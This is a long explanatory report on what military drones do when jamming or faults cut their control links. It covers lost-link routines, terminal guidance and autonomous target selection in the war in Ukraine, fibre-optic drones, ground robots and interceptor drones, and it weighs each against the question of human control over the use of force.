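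The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register, citing the trade magazine Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The command cancelled the routine, and the helicopter flew on.

This matters in war because jamming may let a signal through for a second and then block it again, so a drone could receive one order and lose contact before its operator can send the next. A routine that works after a complete loss of contact may fail when contact comes and goes. The Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since late 2006, and the Navy's spokesman said nothing similar had happened before.

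### The RQ-170 in Iran

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an unarmed American stealth drone used for surveillance. US officials said they lost contact with one on 29 November 2011. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of the drone over the west of the country, but it was on a CIA mission, according to *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011). Iran claimed on 4 December to have brought the drone down, and showed it nearly intact on television four days later. President Obama confirmed that it was American when he asked Iran to return it, according to *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (Los Angeles Times, 2011).

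How Iran got the drone is disputed. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals. By his account, it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The two places were at almost the same altitude, and he said a difference of a few metres explained the damage to the drone's underside.

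Experts told the newspaper that this was technically plausible, and it would explain why the aircraft was intact. But the engineer worked for one of the teams studying the captured drone, and outsiders could not check his story. Iranian officials had reportedly first said that they shot the drone down. A Pentagon spokesman denied any hostile action, and Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the engineer's account.

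The American explanation has gaps too. Officials suspected a malfunction, partly because the drone would otherwise have flown home by itself, according to Dawn (2011). They also thought jamming unlikely because the drone's control signals were encrypted and went directly to a satellite. Encryption makes orders hard to forge but does not stop noise from drowning them out, and the engineer did not claim to have forged any. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that the officials saw no evidence of hacking, though it was not clear how they would know. A catastrophic fault also does not easily explain how the aircraft reached the ground nearly whole.

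A third possibility is that the drone landed in Iran without anyone's intervention. UAS Vision's *US Asks Iran to Return Lost RQ-170* quotes a source who said that the drone would circle when it lost its link, then divert to a nearby airfield if it ran too low on fuel to get home. Another analyst rejected this explanation, and other sources described the programme differently. Fox News was told that the drone would circle and then either return or destroy itself. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AP source* (2011), Singer told the Associated Press that it would circle or land. The real instructions are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drone followed them. If the engineer is right, it did, and a routine meant to prevent its loss led it to land in Iran.

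### What a drone can do without its operator

After losing its link, a drone may carry out decisions that an operator made minutes earlier when approving a target, or that a designer made years earlier when writing the software.

| Programmed response | What people decided, and when | What can go wrong if the scene has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The pilot entered a route before or during the flight | Other aircraft may now be on the route, or the base may be under attack |
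| Circle | Planners chose where and for how long | Air defences may have moved within range, or fuel may run out before the link returns |
| Land elsewhere | Planners listed suitable airfields | The enemy may hold the airfield and capture the drone |
| Destroy itself | Designers and planners set the conditions before the flight | People may be underneath, or the link may have been about to return |
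| Finish an approved attack | An operator chose the target before losing contact | The target may have moved, or civilians may have arrived |
| Choose new targets | Commanders set the area, period and types of target before launch | The drone may attack something that no person would have approved |

Planners combine responses to a lost link. For example, a drone may circle for a while in case the link returns, then head home. The choice between saving the aircraft and destroying it also depends partly on who is below. In February 2009 an electrical failure cut all communications with a Predator near Balad in Iraq. A stored routine shut down the engine and put the aircraft into an unrecoverable spin, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). Nobody was hurt, but the same routine over a town could have killed people. The RQ-170 had a partial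 form of self-destruction, in which some of its software would corrupt itself if it did not receive the right signals. American officials did not know whether this had happened.

Returning and circling involve no new use of force, so the main risks are collision, capture and the loss of the drone. Finishing an attack does involve force, but Trsek (2014), an Air Force officer writing at the Air War College, compares an autonomous aircraft sent against a fixed, approved target to a cruise missile in *Cutting the Cord*. Commanders already launch cruise missiles at targets that planners have checked, and Trsek thinks giving a drone the same task is a smaller step than people imagine.

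The comparison with a cruise missile works for a bridge or a bunker, as long as the drone attacks soon. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour reaches a target 900 kilometres away in an hour. A drone can stay up much longer, and the Predator that vanished in 2017 had been flying for 16 hours. If an operator approves an attack on a bridge early in such a flight, different people may be on the bridge by the end of it. The operator can reduce this risk by setting an expiry time for the approval, after which the drone flies home.

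The approval becomes outdated much faster when the target is moving. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can be up to 8 kilometres away after 10 minutes, anywhere within an area of about 220 square kilometres. After 20 minutes that area is four times as large. If the drone searches all of it for a matching truck, it may well be choosing a new target, even though it is nominally finishing an approved attack.

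Trsek would let commanders set thresholds for when a drone that has lost its link may fire. For example, it might fire only if the object matches stored images closely enough and is near enough to its expected location. Stricter thresholds mean fewer mistakes but more failed missions, and he argues that whoever accepts the greater risk remains responsible for it. He limits the idea to air combat and strikes on planned targets because he accepts that machines may not be able to tell a combatant from a civilian.

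The thresholds test whether the drone has found the right object, which is only part of what a person checks. The F-15E crew over Kosovo saw the church only in the last 12 seconds before impact. If the link had failed then, their weapon would presumably have flown on to the coordinates from headquarters. A strict enough image check might have saved the church by finding no radar there, but it would not have protected a school bus parked beside a real radar.

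### Does needing permission invite jamming?

Singer warned that if robots need a remote operator's permission to fire, an enemy can stop them just by cutting the link. One jammer may protect everything within its range, and it can be used repeatedly. A crewed aircraft doesn't have this weakness because its pilot can still make decisions when the radio fails. Trsek lists removing this weakness as an advantage of autonomous aircraft.

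A robot is easier to stop if it needs a live link at the moment of firing. That doesn't mean it should pick its own targets, because an operator can approve a target before the robot enters the jammed area. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons likewise classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. But an operator can't give advance approval for a target that nobody has found yet, such as a missile launcher that comes out of hiding after the link is lost.

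For such targets, the alternative is to abort. Giving up is easier for a drone than for a ship under attack, because no crew dies if the drone holds its fire. A surveillance drone loses some pictures, and a bomber sent against a bridge can try again the next day. If the enemy jams a constant share of flights and every jammed drone returns safely, the average cost is:

flights per completed attack = 1 / (1 - share of flights jammed)

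If the enemy jams 30% of flights, each completed attack takes 1.4 flights on average. A military that wants a person to look before every shot could reasonably accept that. But if the enemy jams 95%, each attack takes an average of 20 flights, and the target has to stay in place throughout. A mobile launcher will move before a military can make 20 attempts, and a drone defending a ship against a missile has time for only one.

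## Drones that attack after their link is jammed

The Reaper over Afghanistan and the Fire Scout near Washington were large aircraft that could keep flying while their operators tried to reconnect. The small attack drones in the war in Ukraine usually carry a warhead on a one-way flight and often lose contact seconds before they reach the target, too late to wait for the link to return. Both armies have therefore given some of these drones terminal guidance, onboard steering that guides a weapon over the last stretch to its target.

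### Why the link fails near the target

Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how they lose contact. Russian troops surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger jammers to cover wider areas. Ukraine's own jamming also interferes with Ukrainian drones.

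A jammer beside the target has an advantage because it is much closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away, the jammer is 250 metres away, and their transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's signal is stronger at the drone by a factor of:

(10,000 / 250)² = 1,600

The link can also fail without a jammer, because hills, buildings and trees block radio signals. Suppose the pilot's antenna is 10 metres high, the target is a truck 10 kilometres away, and a row of 20-metre trees stands between them, 1 kilometre from the truck. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes about 21 metres above the truck. To hit the truck, the drone has to descend below that height, where the trees block its line of sight to the antenna.

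A steep dive can also disrupt a drone's satellite link by turning its antenna away from the satellite. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* (2026) describes this problem in the Hornet, a longer-range attack drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal.

Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres. A pilot chasing a moving vehicle using images that old will tend to overcorrect.

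### What the software takes over

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone to keep the object in view until impact. On one widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can make small corrections after marking the target, but only while the link works.

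The drone has to track the target because it would often miss if it flew straight ahead. At 25 metres per second, it needs 10 seconds to cross the last 250 metres. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 140 metres in that time.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes such an attack near Borysivka, a Russian-held village close to the border. A reconnaissance drone had detected signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming made both crash. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch, and the drone dived. Near the ground, the drone lost contact with the crew but kept going and exploded against the outer wall, while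 another drone filmed. Nobody knows whether the blast hurt any Russians.

Lipa and his navigator selected the building and approved the attack, so the Bumblebee was a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop. But they could not have stopped it after losing contact. They also never confirmed that anyone was inside, and terminal guidance cannot correct that kind of mistake because it only helps the drone reach whatever the pilot marked.

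Sometimes a drone locks on to a target and then hits something else. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Bat, an American radar-guided bomb, had the same problem in 1945, when its seeker drifted from ships to docks.

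### How often the drones hit

The most widely quoted hit rates come from Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, which reports that about 10 to 20% of attacks succeed without terminal guidance and about 70 to 80% with it. Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and officials, and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but some of those companies sell the guidance modules. The study doesn't give the number of flights or report any independent check. Later articles, such as The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), often repeat the figures without adding new evidence.

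The study calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only if ordinary drones succeed 20% of the time. Going from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. Highly skilled pilots would gain less. They told Bondar that they succeed in 30 to 50% of their attacks without the software, so it would roughly double their success rate. The main benefit may be that ordinary soldiers with a day's training or less can use the software to do better than experts do without it.

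The study also does not make clear which flights its 70 to 80% hit rate covers. A pilot can mark a target only if the drone gets close enough to see it. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 crash or lose contact before locking on, and 45 of the other 60 hit their targets. The hit rate is 75% among drones that locked on but 45% among all that took off. A hit may also fail to disable the target, because the software can usually hit a tank but cannot reliably hit its weakest point.

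Ukrainian figures for 2025 allow a rough check of the 10 to 20% hit rate for ordinary drones. Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits on video that year, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Its forces received 3 million FPV drones, according to an arms-industry representative quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль* (2026). If FPV drones had scored every recorded hit, that would be 27 hits per 100 drones delivered. Other types of drone scored some of them, so the FPV figure must be lower, which is consistent with 10 to 20%. The true rate could be higher, however, because some drones were still in storage at the end of the year and some hits went unfilmed.

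In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, ran trials that are the closest thing to an outside test of terminal guidance. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres and detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. It then had to complete the attack without the pilot. Six of seven manufacturers passed and were recommended for purchase, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). The results show that several systems can complete such an attack under common conditions set by the buyer, but not how often they succeed in combat.

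### Numbers and cost

Drones with terminal guidance were rare at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year. In July 2025, the American-German company Auterion promised 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, according to *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025). That would be enough for about 1% of the FPV drones Ukraine received in 2025.

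The number of AI-guided strikes has grown tenfold in 2026, according to the ministry and Brave1, but they could still be a small share of all drone strikes. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) gives the ministry's count of all successful drone strikes as 105,800 in January and 200,218 in June. If AI had guided 1% of the January strikes, a tenfold increase by June would have raised its share to about 5%.

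Russia has made simple terminal guidance standard on the Molniya, one of its cheapest drones. The aircraft is made of foam and plywood and originally cost about $300. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reports that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

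The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts an ordinary FPV drone at about $400. The cost of a hit is then the price of the drone divided by the hit rate:

| Drone | Price | Assumed hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV, typical pilot | $400 | 15% | $2,700 |
| Ordinary FPV, highly skilled pilot | $400 | 40% | $1,000 |
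| FPV with a $100 module | $500 | 75% | $670 |
| FPV with an Auterion kit at about $1,500 | $1,900 | 75% | $2,500 |

The cost in the last row is somewhat too high, because Auterion's kit includes a camera and radio that the drone would need anyway. With the cheap module, terminal guidance lowers the cost per hit even if the true hit rate is far below 75%. At 19%, a hit would still cost slightly less than one by an ordinary drone with a typical pilot. Nobody has verified the hit rates, but the armies' reason for buying the software does not depend on the rates being exact.

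### Finishing an attack or choosing a target

A drone with terminal guidance attacks a target that a pilot marked, whereas an autonomous weapon system can search an area and choose a target itself, as the Harpy does when attacking radars. News reports often call both kinds "AI drones". The two tasks can use closely related software. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that detects soldiers, tanks, trucks and civilian cars so that a pilot can lock on sooner. CSIS reports that the module can also work without communication on missions to find and destroy targets within a set zone, but the study concludes that no fully autonomous weapons were operating in Ukraine at the time.

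To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators need evidence that it could recognise targets, that nobody was steering it, and that nobody had given it that particular target before launch. A powerful onboard computer does not prove this, because some reconnaissance drones have one too. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses to find targets for other weapons, carries an Nvidia computer from the same family as those investigators found in Russian drones suspected of being autonomous.

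The best-documented model is the Russian V2U. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence credited it with an "ability to autonomously search for and select targets". UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* says that operators could also fly it manually over a Ukrainian mobile network. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* suggested that the drone could find and attack troops by itself if its makers had trained its software well. At that point there was good evidence that Russia had built the V2U to choose targets, but much less evidence that it was doing so in combat.

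According to CSIS's 2026 study, the Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems. Those intercepted in October and November had software trained to recognise objects, but no modem or other means of outside communication. Nobody could have steered or stopped them after launch. Their operators could still have given them a specific building to hit, since the V2U navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the terrain. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and "likely" seems about right.

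The same study describes a case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. The study treats this as evidence that the drones chose targets as a group. But the case is weak evidence of autonomous choice because the attack happened before the modems disappeared, so an operator may have redirected the drones.

There is better evidence for an attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Ukrainian investigators said that people had sent the drone to the general area and that it then chose its own target, most likely the station's propane tanks, as International Business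 Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports. They had found Nvidia computers in the debris of this and other attacks, and noticed that the drones had no communication antennas. The object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

Readable code is much better evidence than a computer chip because it can show what the drone was looking for. The missing antennas make it unlikely that a pilot was steering. The drone hit a wall, so the investigators can only infer that it was aiming at the propane tanks, and they are all on one side of the war. Even so, this is the strongest published case of a drone in Ukraine choosing what to attack. If the investigators are right, no human was in or on the loop during the final attack.

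A Ukrainian official has made a similar claim about the MS001, a version of the long-range Shahed drone. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that the official called it a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. This is one person's account of a captured drone, and the drone's Nvidia computer could also be used for navigation.

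Ukraine may also have tested drones that attack after losing contact. According to Сизов (2026), *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that drones in an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier lost contact after entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them on their own. Ukrainians later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. This is weak evidence, because the damage does not show which weapon caused it or who or what chose the target. Kokhanovskyy also said the technology was not widely used.

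Operation Spiderweb falls between the two kinds of attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, AI guided them along their planned routes, and that their warheads armed automatically when the drones detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the kind of aircraft in advance, but a drone without a signal may have selected the individual aircraft it hit.

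Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in 2026 that the systems on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. His account fits the rest of the evidence about Ukraine's side, though he is not an outside observer.

### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so neither jammers nor trees can block them. The pilot can watch the target until impact and steer away if it turns out to be the wrong one. A pilot cannot do this with any of the systems with terminal guidance after they lose their link.

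According to CSIS's 2026 study, the cable adds weight, leaves less capacity for explosives, and shortens the flight. The drone also can't fly further than the length of its cable, which can snag or break. Each drone still needs a pilot's full attention, so fibre doesn't help a smaller army that wants one soldier to control several drones.

Both sides used fibre-optic drones on a large scale despite these drawbacks. The Institute for the Study of War explains that both had trouble making AI drones work at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. StrategyPage's *Winning* claims that fibre guides 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's, but gives no source for these figures. In 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that supplies of fibre-optic drones were increasing (*Pace of drone supplies to Ukraine’s Armed Forces has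 increased significantly*, 2026).

The spread of fibre-optic drones shows that an army can keep a human in control of its drones despite jamming. Within the cable's range, it can do this by accepting a smaller warhead. Beyond that range, for example in attacks hundreds of kilometres inside Russia, it needs either a radio or satellite link that survives jamming or software that can finish the attack without a link.

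### Ground robots

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. Some robots fired machine guns, while others cleared mines. The surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. People controlled the robots remotely, although CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation.

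In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time. He said the defenders surrendered and no Ukrainians were hurt. The Decoder warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous" and points to the remotely controlled robots at Lyptsi. Zelenskyy's account is a government's claim about its own success, and nothing in it suggests that machines decided when to fire.

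Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to Zelenskyy, but few of these were assaults. Haber.ba's *Ukrajina pokreće “Vojsku robota”* (2026) reports that in January the robots mostly carried supplies and ammunition and evacuated the wounded. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a type armed with a machine gun, which an operator aims and fires with a tablet from a sheltered position, sometimes hundreds of metres away.

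A ground robot that loses its link can stop, hold its fire, and wait, though the enemy may then destroy or capture it. An FPV drone that stops steering in a dive will crash. Militaries are therefore under less pressure to let a ground robot fire on its own, at least while it is attacking. The pressure is greater when the robot guards a trench, because the enemy could jam it and then walk past.

### The "Army of Robots"

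Fedorov, who built up Ukraine's drone programme and left the defence ministry in July 2026, announced the "Army of Robots" on 26 September. The private initiative plans to invest in companies, develop its own technology and test it with the military, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Fedorov wants humanoid robots to take over simple but dangerous jobs near the front, such as reloading a machine gun or changing a battery. He also aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months.

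Reports differ on his goal for the first year. The Indian Express describes it as the first successful assault on an enemy position without infantry, but Zelenskyy said such an assault had already happened in April. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026) describes it as the first joint operation in which robots and drones communicate through algorithms, which would be new.

How much control people would keep is also unclear. According to the project's AI-generated promotional video, people will control the machines from a safe distance, but Mediafax reports that the humanoid robots are meant to operate autonomously alongside drones. Both could be true if people set the mission and the robots carry it out, but the important question would then be who approves each shot. The project is still looking for engineers, so its announced goals show what Fedorov wants but aren't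 evidence that robots can do it.

### If the target surrenders or a civilian appears

If a soldier surrenders after a pilot has marked him as the target and the link has failed, a drone with the kind of terminal guidance now in use will continue the attack. According to CSIS's 2026 study, the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background and does not classify it. It would therefore keep tracking a soldier who had raised his hands. More advanced software can label an object as a person or a car, but CSIS describes no function in any of these systems that would recognise a surrender or call off an attack because a civilian had come near.

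A jammed link matters more when the drone's targets are people than when they are empty vehicles. Almost a third of the drone hits that Ukraine recorded in 2025 were on enemy personnel, according to Military Times. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, but a pilot who has lost the link can't see the surrender or stop the drone.

How long this lasts depends on the distance at which he loses contact after marking the target:

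time without control = distance left to fly / speed

Ukrainian developers have extended the range at which their software can recognise a target from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. The longer range helps a drone get through wider areas of jamming, but it can also lengthen the time in which nobody can stop it. At 25 metres per second, a drone that loses contact 300 metres from its target flies for 12 seconds without human control. From 1 kilometre it flies for 40 seconds, and from 2 kilometres for 80. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 56 metres in 40 seconds, enough to come out of a house and reach a truck the drone is targeting.

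Once jamming cuts the link, a pilot cannot call off a drone whose terminal guidance keeps tracking the target. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and a shell can take half a minute or more to land. The drone's pilot at least saw the target shortly before losing contact, whereas many gunners never see theirs. But a shell lands where the crew aimed it, while the drone will follow a surrendering soldier who walks away. Without terminal guidance, an FPV drone would probably have crashed when the jamming began, so the guidance removes an accidental safeguard.

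Commanders can shorten the time a drone flies without human control by telling pilots to mark targets as late as the jamming allows. If the jammer's range is 300 metres, the pilot doesn't need to lock on from 2 kilometres away, but may lose the drone by waiting too long. Commanders can also restrict terminal guidance to vehicles and equipment, or use fibre-optic drones near civilians. Programming the drone to abort whenever it loses contact would protect people who surrender, but would defeat the purpose of the software, which is to continue the attack without a link. Designers could try to make the software recognise raised hands, but soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands at every drone, even when they weren't surrendering.

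These precautions don't work for a drone that searches for its own target, because no pilot marks the target. As with the Harpy, people can only set limits before launch. In Zaporizhzhia, if the investigators are right, the people who launched the drone sent it towards a petrol station in a city, where anyone could have expected civilians.

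## Robots fighting robots

When one drone attacks another in the air, the target has no one aboard who could surrender, and no bystanders are near the explosion. The case for having a person check before every shot therefore seems weaker than in an attack on a truck or a trench. There is also less time to check, because both drones are moving fast. Ukraine now uses interceptor drones on a large scale to destroy Shaheds in flight. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities by the thousand.

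### From radar cue to impact

An interception starts when a radar detects something. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes an air-defence post outside Kyiv where the commander watches a tablet connected to a central radar system. A circle on the screen marks the airspace his unit protects, and a red marker shows an approaching drone. His unit has machine guns, but interceptor crews also need radar to find their target, because a drone's camera covers only a small part of the sky.

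The P1-SUN, a widely used Ukrainian interceptor, takes off vertically, tips forward and flies at about 350 kilometres per hour, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication. It can ram a Shahed and carries a small charge in its nose. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026) describe the course for P1-SUN crews that they took as American soldiers. Each crew has a pilot and a navigator. The navigator, ideally the more experienced, manages the route, keeps a directional antenna pointed at the interceptor and talks the pilot towards the target. The pilot launches and arms the interceptor, finds the target with the camera, overtakes it and destroys it. The entry test was only an obstacle course, but nearly half the class failed it.

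Software can take over parts of this work. In a demonstration that DroneXL (2026) reported in June, a pilot flew a P1-SUN interceptor towards a decoy until the decoy's shape was clear on the screen, ordered the automatic targeting system to follow it, and let go of the controls. The interceptor then steered itself, and the pilot's last act was to press a button for the final strike.

The same month, Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that a more automated interceptor had shot down a Shahed in the Kharkiv region. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) quotes his account, in which the operator selects a target with one click and the drone flies to it, recognises it and steers into it.

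| Step | Pilot flies throughout | P1-SUN with automatic targeting | One-click interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Crew | Crew | Operator |
| Fly towards it | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Recognise it on camera | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Follow it | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Order the strike | Pilot, at the end | Pilot, at the end | Operator, before the drone has seen the target |

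A person selects the target for each of the three interceptors, so all three are semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop. But the one-click operator knows less than the other two operators when he approves the attack. According to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, he watches the target's movements and gives the command to strike, and the system finds and recognises the Shahed only after that. If another aircraft is near the target, the drone could lock on to the wrong one.

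Fedorov said the system automates 95% of the interception. It is unclear what he was counting, and the figure is a poor measure of human control because choosing the target may be both a small share of the work and the most important decision.

Other interceptors fall in between. Merops, from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, attacks by itself once a pilot has brought it within sight of the target, DroneXL reports. The Octopus, which Ukraine developed with Western partners including the United Kingdom, uses image recognition for its final approach, according to the American think tank FPRI (2026).

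In April 2026, Bower and Martire called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality". They argued that it needs costly radars, cameras and computers, and that its AI models are unreliable and sensitive to the environment. Two months later, Fedorov announced a successful combat trial. Both sides may be right, because one trial shows that such an interception can succeed, but not that it is cheap or works in fog.

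### Results in 2025 and 2026

Interceptor drones destroyed 1,100 attack drones between the start of September 2025 and roughly mid-November, or about 15 a day, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Interceptor drones destroy more than 150 enemy attack UAVs since early November*. The pace then rose. NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026) reports that on 23 April 2026 a defence ministry adviser credited the P1-SUN alone with shooting down more than 3,000 Shaheds since the start of the year, or about 27 a day.

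It is less clear how often a single interceptor succeeds. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports a mission success rate above 60% and production of 100,000 interceptors in a year. If all of them had flown and 60% had succeeded, they would have destroyed 60,000 drones, far more than the autumn count suggests. Many were probably still in storage or used for training or against reconnaissance drones. The 60% may also exclude flights that never got near a target.

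Ukrainian interceptors have also been used in the Persian Gulf. When Iranian drones got through American air defences there, the interceptors and Ukrainian specialists helped protect American bases, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

Russia responded by making its drones faster. An ordinary Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres per hour, while some jet-powered versions reach 500 or more. Russia launched about 450 of the faster drones in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian data in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. In early July, Ukraine's military invited manufacturers to show interceptors that could catch the jet-powered drones. Many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres per hour, and some crashed.

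The share of jet drones that Ukraine stops has since partly recovered. It was about 55% in September, according to UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026), and 66% in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives 77% for the week of 22 to 28 November. Ukraine stopped roughly 90% of the slower drones throughout. All these figures come from the Ukrainian side and include drones stopped by missiles, aircraft, gunfire and jamming as well as by interceptor drones, so the interceptors' share of the improvement is unknown.

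Some air-defence units did better and reported intercepting about 80% of jet drones by late October. But restrictions on American satellite services threatened that progress, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). A military can therefore lose its links when a foreign supplier restricts service, even if no enemy jams them.

A Ukrainian brigade says one of its ground robots shot down a jet-powered Shahed drone on 23 November (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). A soldier may well have aimed and fired the robot's weapon by remote control.

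### Five seconds to look

How long a pilot can look at a target depends on how fast the two aircraft approach each other. Suppose the interceptor's camera shows what the target is from 500 metres away, and the gap closes at 100 metres per second. The time budget is then:

500 / 100 = 5 seconds

When an interceptor is 5 seconds from collision, its pilot has 3 seconds to decide if the picture takes half a second to reach him, his order takes another half-second to return, and the interceptor needs one second for its final turn. He can recognise a familiar shape in that time, but he probably can't resolve a doubt about an unfamiliar one.

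The pilot's time to act depends heavily on the direction of approach. A P1-SUN flying at 350 kilometres per hour that chases a Shahed flying at 180 closes at 47 metres per second, so its pilot has almost 11 seconds from the same 500 metres. If the two meet head-on, they close at 147 metres per second and the pilot has 3.4 seconds.

Chasing a drone gives the pilot more time, but only a fast interceptor can do it. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* describes an interceptor flying at 310 kilometres per hour behind a Shahed flying at 300. The interceptor would take six minutes to gain one kilometre, and the Shahed would fly 30 kilometres in that time. The usual rule is that an interceptor should be at least 25% faster than its target. By that rule, an interceptor chasing a jet drone at 500 kilometres per hour should fly at 625 or more, but ABC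 News reports that the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach only 300 to 400.

Ukraine is therefore also testing head-on attacks, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*. An interceptor flying at 350 kilometres per hour and a jet drone flying at 500 approach each other at 236 metres per second. If they start 500 metres apart, they meet in 2.1 seconds, and the delays in the example take up 2 of those seconds.

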